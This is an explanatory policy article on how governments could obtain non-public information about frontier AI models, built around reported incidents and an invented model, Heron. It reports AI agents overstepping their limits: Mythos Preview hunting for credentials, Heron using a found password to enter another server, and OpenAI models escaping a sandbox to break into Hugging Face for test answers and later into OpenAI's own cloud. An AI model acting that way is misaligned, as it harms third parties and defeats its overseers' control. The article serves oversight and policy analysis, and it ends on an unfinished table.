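# Government access to non-public information about high-risk frontier AI models

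## What developers know about their models and what governments ask to see

Government access to non-public information about frontier AI models means that the companies building the most capable AI models tell public authorities, in confidence, what they do not publish about those models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, able to write, program and do many other kinds of work, that is at or near the highest capability of its time. The group changes quickly. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and several already have successors.

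The company that trains a model, its developer, knows how it built the model, what the model did in tests and how its own staff use it. Officials want some of this information because a frontier model may help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, or may act in ways its developer did not intend. The European Union and several American states now require some disclosure by law, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests models. Disclosure gives a government information about a model, while testing lets its staff examine the model itself. Where the law requires permission, the developer must get it before training or selling the model.

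### From plan to release

A developer begins by deciding how large a training run it can afford. It reserves chips and estimates the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the run will take. Sexton likens this to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. For frontier models the count is on the order of 10^25 or 10^26, the second being a one followed by 26 zeros. So the developer knows that a large model is coming months before an outsider could see any sign of it. Competitors would value that knowledge too, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

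*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its network connect. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters that block harmful requests. The company deploys the resulting system to its own staff, customers or both, and monitors it afterwards.

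Developers learn something different about a model at each stage. Cleaning the data shows what the model will be trained on and what dangerous material the filters removed. Pre-training shows how much compute was actually used and gives the first signs of what the model can do. During post-training, staff see how the model behaves and misbehaves, and they save snapshots for testing. They also test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Internal use shows how the model acts in long, real tasks, and monitoring after release shows what customers do with it.

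Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs of very strong abilities worried the company enough to hold the model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review, which it had never done before. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. On 7 April Anthropic announced it and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. By then, staff had observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions. The model searched for credentials it was not supposed to have, and when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it also stopped everyone else's similar jobs. The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only once people gave the model real work, so an official who saw only the review's results would have missed it too.

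Developers used each of the best-known models internally for months before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), and some models may never be released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that it had an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

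### Seven kinds of non-public information

Training inputs are the data, computing power and methods that went into a model. The public sees only an outline of them. Anthropic describes the data for Mythos Preview as a proprietary mix of web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* likewise lists the broad ways the company gets its data, such as crawling, licensing and human annotation.

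Besides the scores in a launch announcement, test results include the questions, the exact conditions, the logs, and the runs that went badly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely tell from published material whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by reviewers at a Norwegian research centre, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on in-house test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers.

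The public usually knows that a model has safeguards, the measures that keep it from causing harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), for instance, describes how Claude Fable 5 hands risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Failures of safeguards are harder to see from outside. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected 133 million chats, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No customer or official could have spotted it, and a duty to report it would have produced nothing during those eleven months because Anthropic did not know of it either.

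A trained model is in effect its weights, so anyone who copies them can run it on suitable hardware without paying for the training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a foreign government with stolen weights could rapidly adapt an American model to its own ends. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection, from one that deters hobbyists to one that could withstand the world's most capable attackers. According to AI Frontiers, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second level. Companies publish such summaries but withhold the details, because a full list of defences would also help a thief.

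Charnock and colleagues would ask a company what tasks it gives its models internally, how long the models work without human direction, which staff have access, and what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews. They are concerned with what they call privileged tasks, such as doing AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure, where a faulty or compromised model could damage its successors.

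Incidents are events in which a model or a safeguard caused harm or nearly did. They can change a developer's view of its products. After incidents during cybersecurity tests, for example, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

Usage data cover how many people use a model and for what. Developers have these data when customers use the model through the company's servers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers who publish their weights for anyone to download often cannot monitor use at all. These developers may therefore not have the usage figures that a rule would require them to report.

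Some of these kinds of information are much more dangerous to share than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates information about a company's structure as a fairly low security risk, since much of it is public or nearly so, and technical assets such as weights as the highest. A government can learn a good deal about how a company guards its weights without holding a copy of them.

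### Five ways for a government to find out

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron from February to May. Staff start using it on 1 June, and tests that week show that it can find previously unknown software flaws without help. On 12 July, while working on a coding task, Heron comes across a password and uses it to enter another company's server. The developer releases Heron to customers on 15 September. On 10 November, the developer discovers that its biology filter has not run for one group of customers since the launch.

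With regular filings, officials would receive reports on fixed dates. California and New York, for example, ask large developers for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. They argue that fixed dates are easier to enforce, while reports after each change are more informative but rely on the company to notice the change. They concede that officials may be unable to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their published frameworks and reports leave a written record that others can later check. That argument seems stronger for published claims than for confidential ones, which have few readers who could catch an error.

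Governments can also require developers to report certain events. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, distinguishes these formal, one-way reports, triggered by a defined event, from the continuing and usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge. If the definition of an event is too broad, serious reports get lost among trivial ones, and if it is vague, each company interprets it in its own way. Even with a good definition, reports of failures leave out the ordinary operations that came before them, so a regulator has no baseline, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

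Officials can also ask questions, which is the most flexible method. But they need to know whom to ask and about what, and they may not know this if a model never leaves the company. The method is also weaker when officials can't compel answers. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents in 2026, a member of Congress wrote to the company, and a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists the questions it had not fully answered. These included which models and dates the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and how close one model came to obtaining funds. A regulator with the legal power to demand answers would be better placed than a lone legislator, but would still need to know what to ask.

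Testing can reveal things about a model that its developer does not know. Brundage and colleagues list forms of access that range from sending the model questions to using versions with few safeguards, training the model further, and examining its internal workings. Governments have some advantages in testing. CSET describes evaluations of chemical and biological risk that draw on classified data, and notes that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Charnock and colleagues report that British and American government testers were given non-public versions of companies' filters and found ways around them, which the companies then used to strengthen their safeguards. But governments learn little about how a company behaves from testing its model.

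Staff on site could see that as well. They can interview employees, sit in on meetings, follow a whole procedure and read internal logs. The closest examples involve private assessors. According to Charnock and colleagues, a member of the non-profit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used them. The companies could redact what they had shared, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Officials admitted on similar terms would see a lot but might not be free to report much of it.

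For Heron, the dates might run as follows, if filings fall due at the end of each quarter and serious incidents within 15 days.

| Way of learning | When | What officials learn about Heron | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular filings | 30 June | Heron exists, staff use it, and the developer has judged the risk | The July break-in, until 30 September; anything the developer leaves out |
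| Notice of events | By 27 July | The break-in; in November, the filter fault if it meets the definition | Heron's existence until July; its skill at finding flaws |
| Answers on request | Some weeks after they ask | Whatever the question covers, such as how far people check Heron's work | Whatever nobody thought to ask |
| Testing the model | August, before release | What Heron can do, perhaps more than the developer had found | How staff use it and how well the company guards its weights |
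| Staff on site | From June | The break-in within hours, and how managers responded | Rooms and records outside the agreed terms |

The methods support one another. Officials learn from a filing in June that there is something to test in August, and they can use the test to check the filing. None of the methods would reliably have exposed the filter fault before November, although a resident official who read the filter's logs might have found it.

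### Publication and permission

All five differ from publication, which gives the same facts to everyone. Developers publish mainly through three kinds of document. A system card describes one model's abilities, test results and safeguards at launch. A safety framework explains how the company generally assesses and limits severe risks; Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic also issues risk reports, which cover all its models together. These documents can be long (the August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages) and still be incomplete. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, lists an appendix that the company redacted entirely. According to The Next Web, the company cut from the August report an incident that a Claude model reviewing the text rated among the most informative about the model's alignment. A government with a right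 to the full reports could read the material withheld from the public.

None of the five amounts to a licence. An official could read every filing on Heron, test the model for a month, conclude that it is dangerous and still have no power to stop the launch. Granting or refusing permission requires separate legal authority, which a government can use without routine disclosure. In 2026 an American export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic, as Simula describes, shut both models down for every user to comply. Disclosure can still inform the use of such powers. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends mandatory reports of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles so that governments know when to restrain development.

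### Why rules use tiers

Rules sort models or developers into tiers with different disclosure requirements because most models pose little severe danger, reports cost money to write, and officials have limited time to read them. The trigger is the fact that puts a model or developer in a tier. Training compute has been the usual trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the model will do.

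Training compute is a rough proxy, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Sexton cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025 and that 239 will have passed 10^26 by 2030. A threshold meant to cover a handful of models may eventually cover hundreds. Sexton would prefer triggers that officials can adjust and that depend on what a model can do. Other rules and proposals are based on a company's revenue or the number of people who use its system, so they cover different models.

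## The argument for telling governments what the public is not told

Tiers settle which developers owe a government information. Whether any of them should owe it is a separate matter, and the case in favour rests on five premises:

1. Developers hold facts about the safety of their models that governments lack.
2. Governments can do something useful with those facts.
3. Companies will not disclose enough unprompted.
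4. Some of the facts are dangerous or costly to publish.
5. Officials can understand what they receive and use it well.

The argument for confidential reporting to governments depends on publication being harmful and on officials being able to use the reports. If publication were harmless, companies could tell everyone instead.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 bears on all five premises. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had gone to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

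OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. As far as anyone has reported, nobody told them to. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the account of OpenAI's 26 August technical report in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

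OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before July. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that led responders to the same board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

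No American law clearly obliged OpenAI to report any of this. A California official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies knew. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

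### What developers know and who could act on it

The incident supports the premise that developers know things governments don't. People at OpenAI knew in May that agents were getting out onto the internet, and nothing on the public record suggests that any official knew. But as with the gap in Anthropic's filters, a duty to report could have covered only what somebody inside the company had recognised. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, other staff handled the June alert, and apparently nobody connected the two in time.

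Governments hold relevant knowledge too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on defence policy, finds that technical expertise in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and that those companies are short of expertise in national security. Officials may therefore understand the significance of a company's report better than the engineer who wrote it.

Whether officials could act on the information depends on the danger. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, where it helped industry and regulators spot recurring risks. But a new ability in an AI model may appear only once before it matters, leaving no pattern to spot.

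*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out in more detail what a government might do. It covers AI abilities that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It borrows from a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits to publish until the maker has had time to fix it.

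Their scheme has three roles. A finder, usually the developer but possibly an outside researcher, reports evidence of a dangerous ability. A coordinator, which they want Congress to place inside the US government, collects the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, the agencies and companies able to respond. The purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes public knowledge.

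In the invented case of Heron, the developer learns in the first week of June that the model can find unknown software flaws, and releases it on 15 September. Under this scheme, the developer reports the test result at once. The coordinator passes it to a cybersecurity agency, which asks the developer to run Heron on the software that hospitals and power companies use. The makers of that software write patches, and the agency warns hospitals to install them. This gives defenders about fourteen weeks before customers get Heron, instead of none. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar case, in which officials and developers use a new hacking ability to defend critical infrastructure.

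In their other worked example, someone improves a freely available biological design tool, making it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Human vulnerability to pathogens can't be fixed in fourteen weeks, so governments can only follow progress and develop countermeasures gradually. For dangers such as deceptive or autonomous models, O'Brien and colleagues find that no agency is clearly responsible. Companies that rent out computing power could still help by tightening security, keeping records and cutting off customers who break the rules. But the premise that governments can act looks strong for software flaws, weaker for biology, and weakest for models that escape their developers' control.

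### Why silence does not force disclosure

Economists have a reason to expect firms to disclose without any law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers treat silence as bad news, which pushes sellers to disclose. Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers pay more for models they believe are safer. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average score, 50, so any developer above 50 gains by publishing. The average among the silent developers is then 25, so those above 25 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

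This works only if publishing does not harm the developer. Suppose lawsuits, lost secrets or bad press do harm equivalent to losing 20 points. A developer with a score of 40 then ends up with 20 if it publishes, the same score customers assume for the silent developers below it, so every developer under 40 stays silent. If the harm is equivalent to 50 points, no developer publishes.

Customers also have to know that the developer has a result to publish. In 1985, Ronald Dye analyzed what happens without this condition. If customers think there is an even chance that a developer never ran the test, a developer that ran it and scored below about 41 does better to keep quiet, because customers cannot tell it from one that did not. The easiest way to have nothing to disclose is then not to test. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues similarly worry, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*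 (2024), that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may lead companies to run fewer rigorous ones. Arnold and Llerena would address this by requiring a minimum amount of testing as well as reporting.

The theory overlooks that the people at risk from an unsafe model are often not the developer's customers. In June, Hugging Face had no purchase it could withhold to punish OpenAI for its silence. Some customers may even see a model's skill at hacking as a reason to buy it. Outsiders also could not infer bad news from the lack of a statement about the message board, because they did not know it existed. Companies that disclose problems may also fare worse. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, forthcoming companies attract more scrutiny than others.

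The evidence on what companies publish mostly fits this gloomier version. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100, recorded an average of 40 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The questions and the list of companies changed between editions, so the fall overstates how much less any one developer disclosed, but an average of 40 is still low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report capability test results while few report results on responsible behaviour, which is roughly what one would expect if companies publish what helps them sell.

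The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has looked at whether they promise to inform governments. In its winter 2025 assessment, it found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed protections above the second of its safety levels. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Chinese developers have a legal duty to report unlawful content, which is different from catastrophic risk. The institute might have missed private arrangements with agencies.

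The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, the month of the breach, graded companies on information sharing, from B+ for Anthropic to D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. It urged OpenAI to promise to notify authorities whenever a model crosses one of the company's risk thresholds.

Companies disclose some things without being legally required to. The day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described another model that had escaped its sandbox, and Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models in the following weeks. But each company chose what to disclose and when, and much of the information came out only after a victim had gone public. CNAS expects voluntary sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as the downsides of transparency grow, and the arithmetic above supports that expectation.

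### What should stay confidential, and from whom

Some facts would do harm if they were made public. A description of an unrepaired software flaw, or of a reliable way around a biology filter, helps attackers before it helps anyone else. This danger often passes with time. For example, by late August OpenAI could publish a long account of its agents' behavior that might have served as a guide for attackers in early July.

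Harm to the company is a weaker reason for secrecy. Kolt and colleagues write that developers fear losing commercial secrets to competitors, damaging their reputation, being sued, and suffering all of this while competitors disclose nothing. The public has some interest in protecting trade secrets, because they reward research, but much less in protecting a company from embarrassment. Confidential reporting protects trade secrets and reputations equally, and a developer that wants to avoid publicity has a strong incentive to describe embarrassing information as a security risk.

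Kolt and colleagues would handle this by sending different facts to different readers.

| What developers would report | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computing power, data, training methods, usage figures | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
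| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, staff and customer screening, and occasions when these failed | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

A biosecurity agency might receive reports about pathogens and a cybersecurity agency might receive reports about hacking, so that no single office holds all the reports. Only developers that contribute reports would receive them from others, which gives each a reason to join. Competitors and outside experts might see a report without the developer's name, but officials would see the name. If the scheme were voluntary, developers could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith.

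Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A new training method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so it could belong in the first row or the last. Their biology examples are also awkward, because they protect a trade secret more tightly than a hazard. Only officials would get the list of biological data used in training, but competitors and independent experts would get the results of tests of whether a model can help someone obtain a pandemic pathogen. As safeguards, they would require outside experts to have very good information security and would let developers show the most dangerous findings to only some officials.

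The proposal leaves the timing of reports open. Developers might report a set number of days before or after release, or whenever a model crosses a threshold of ability or risk, which is harder to define. Officials might receive reports before competitors do. Timing matters because a report tied to release would not have disclosed the unreleased OpenAI model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

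### Whether officials can use what they receive

Kolt and colleagues would require a government body that receives reports to keep secrets, understand the material, have the authority and staff to respond, and judge impartially. They describe this combination as a new "muscle" for governments to develop. The argument also assumes that officials will neither misuse the information nor lose it to hackers.

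Regulators' capacity is currently weak. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their advice on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. But they also think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed technical rules. If so, reading reports is one of the more realistic jobs to give them. For example, an official who doesn't know how to build a sandbox can still ask why staff let a test continue after agents had left one.

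Governments may also learn to handle this information by receiving it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, favour reporting rules partly because such rules let governments practise collecting, analysing and sharing information securely before they need to act on it. They argue that a government that waits for certainty will start too late, because institutions take so long to build. The last premise is therefore partly a forecast. Early reports may go to people who can do little with them, which is a drawback to weigh against the later benefit.

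Arnold and Llerena warn that reports sent to a state agency with limited authority burden society and bring little benefit. They want states to pass national-security matters to the federal government and are puzzled that some state laws restrict this.

### Publication and auditors as alternatives

After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on OpenAI for "radical transparency" and asked it to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. His request has considerable merit, because confidential reports don't allow for public analysis. Arnold and Llerena observe that within days academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were analysing the breach in public, and that their questions helped everyone understand it.

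Much of the disagreement goes away if companies tell the government first and the public later. A company can report a flaw to the government within days, while it is still unfixed, and publish a fuller account once it has been fixed. Officials then need the right to share what they know, because a permanently secret report benefits the developer more than anyone else. Arnold and Llerena would let officials warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

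Companies could also share non-public information with independent auditors, who often know more about AI than officials do. A company may speak more freely to someone who can't prosecute it. OpenAI let the evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigate the breach. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. But they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. So their report could not establish what OpenAI knew and when.

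A law could give auditors better terms. The bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly outside audits. But even with better terms, an auditor cannot compare a report with classified intelligence or direct a hospital to patch its systems. Auditors are good at checking whether the reports that governments receive are accurate, and Kolt and colleagues give them that job.

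### Overload, false reassurance and capture

Too many reports can overwhelm the people who read them. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capability were too vague. When definitions are vague, a company that fears punishment for not reporting will report everything. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, an American channel for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. Vague definitions can also lead to too few reports if companies doubt that the law protects them when they report. The coordinator in the proposed scheme is there partly to sort reports, and O'Brien and colleagues want developers and agencies to agree on a common language for ranking them.

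Arnold and Llerena would widen the range of reportable events to include anything surprising or indicative of a security failure, which makes sorting them harder. To compensate, they would ask for only a brief notice at first, with details later if officials want them, and for periodic summaries of events that need no urgent response. This seems workable if officials read the brief notices.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was objecting to which models the bill covered, but the same danger applies to reporting in general. At a hearing in August 2026, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law that the state did pass. Officials who receive no reports can't tell whether nothing happened, what happened fell below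 the threshold, or companies are ignoring the rule. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to catch it. Without some check of this kind, a reporting rule can create the false sense of security that Newsom described.

One worry about capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, is that large companies can afford rules that would put small ones out of business. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked California in August 2026 to strengthen its existing law. The company may have changed its mind, or it may find rules more attractive once it can meet them easily. Winter and Bullock expect measures like reporting to impose only negligible burdens on AI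 companies, and a rule can exempt small developers altogether. The idea that only contributors should receive reports is more troubling, since a small developer without the staff to file them would also miss the safety warnings.

The other reason is that officials who learn about AI from developers' reports may come to see it as developers do. Kolt did his part of the proposal at Google DeepMind and two of his co-authors worked there, so the industry helped design even the remedy. The proposal gives outside experts a formal role in advising governments on what to ask for, which would help, but governments will still depend on developers to some extent as long as companies employ most of the people who understand the models.

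### What an earlier report might have changed

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, criticises the fact that what policymakers learn about the breach depends on voluntary disclosure. Under a rule like the one Kolt and colleagues describe, OpenAI would probably have had to report what its internal team saw in late May, because they count near misses as incidents and their cybersecurity examples include using a system to enter a network without authorisation. With a 15-day deadline, the same as California's, officials would have received the report around 11 June, nearly three weeks before the start of July, when the breach became possible. The 27 June alert would have led to a report by 12 July, four days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and perhaps after the agents had got in.

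An official who received the June report could hardly have warned Hugging Face, because nobody had guessed that it was the target. The official could have asked how the agents reached the internet and whether they still could. But OpenAI's own staff saw the June alert and let the evaluation continue, so a lack of information was not the only problem. Someone with no stake in finishing the test might have judged the same facts differently, and so might a senior manager who had to sign the report. Without the power to stop the test, the official could only have urged OpenAI to stop it.

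A break-in would have been harder to dismiss than a near miss, and one may have occurred. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. A June warning to check that test environments were really closed might also have helped other developers, given what Anthropic and Meta later disclosed about theirs.

Earlier reporting would therefore more likely have shortened the episode than prevented it. Hugging Face complained to law enforcement about an unknown attacker, and five days passed before OpenAI identified itself. If the complaint and the June report had reached the same office, an official there could have connected them and called OpenAI. The delay mattered because on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents began another break-in, this time into OpenAI's own systems, and eventually gained administrator-level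 access to part of its cloud infrastructure, as Sabin reports.

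## The American reporting rule of 2023 to 2025, with tiers set by computing power

Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, the US government required some AI developers to tell it about their models in confidence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, eighteen months before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had no clear duty to report its escaped agents in 2026. The order's main threshold, training compute above 10^26 operations, remains in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 operations.

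### What the order required

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Under the Act, a president can demand reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony (Federal Register, 2024). The order used only the power to demand reports. It gave officials no right to test models and did not require developers to get permission to train or sell them.

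AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a copy of the order in a public database of AI policy, lists what developers had to report. They had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, and state who owned and held the model weights and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response. The order named tests of whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help someone obtain biological weapons. It did not mention usage figures or incidents.

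These duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models that work across many subjects, have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily be modified to do so. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards. Developers could not apply this definition before training, so the order also set measurable thresholds to use until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

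A developer had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference. Presumably the threshold was lower because biological models are much smaller than chatbots but could still help someone design a pathogen. Since the lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, a general model could learn from a great deal of biological data and still face only the higher one.

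Companies also had to report large computing clusters, meaning linked machines in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

### The proposed quarterly rule

The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning to develop such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule to replace this single survey.

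Under the proposal, a company would email the department every quarter if it planned, within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above the capacity threshold. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to clarify any unclear answer. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row and could then stop.

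If the developer of Heron, the invented model that trains from February to May, had planned the run by mid-October and expected it to exceed the line, officials would have learned about Heron from the developer's notice of 15 October, four months before training began. They would have learned much later about Heron's break-in of 12 July, because the rule required no notice of incidents. They might have found out in August, but only if the developer had another large run planned, so that its notice of 15 July prompted questions, and one of those questions covered the break-in.

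The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds in September 2024. It noted that 10^26 was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would at first have mostly covered companies' plans. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15, which is a small burden for firms that can afford such training runs.

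Because of the proposal's legal basis, the department had to present its questions as a study of the defence industry rather than of public safety. It argued, for example, that it needed safety results because arms makers would build these models into their products and had to know whether the models were reliable. In return, the Act gives companies strong confidentiality by forbidding officials to publish the answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defence.

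Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November, and the department never issued a final version. Because Biden had acted without new legislation, Trump could end the programme by signing an order.

### Why compute

The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists several things California's Department of Technology must weigh when it reviews the state's definition of a frontier developer. Three of them suit any trigger: whether a company can tell before training that the rule will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two and fairly well on the third.

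A developer can estimate its compute in advance with a short formula, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 in a well-known study of how language models improve with scale:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads, each somewhat shorter than a word. For every token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The proposed rule also counted each multiply-and-add step as two operations.

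Suppose a developer plans a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of training text. At about six operations per parameter per token, pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10 per cent below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Each token in this stage takes about eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it, so about 1.25 trillion tokens would use up the remaining 10^25 operations.

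Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If 5 × 10^10 of the trillion parameters are active at a time, the same pre-training takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth as many. The resulting model would probably be weaker than one that used all its parameters, but not twenty times weaker in any useful sense.

| Invented model | Parameters active per token | Tokens | Compute | Over its line? |
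|---|---|---|---|---|
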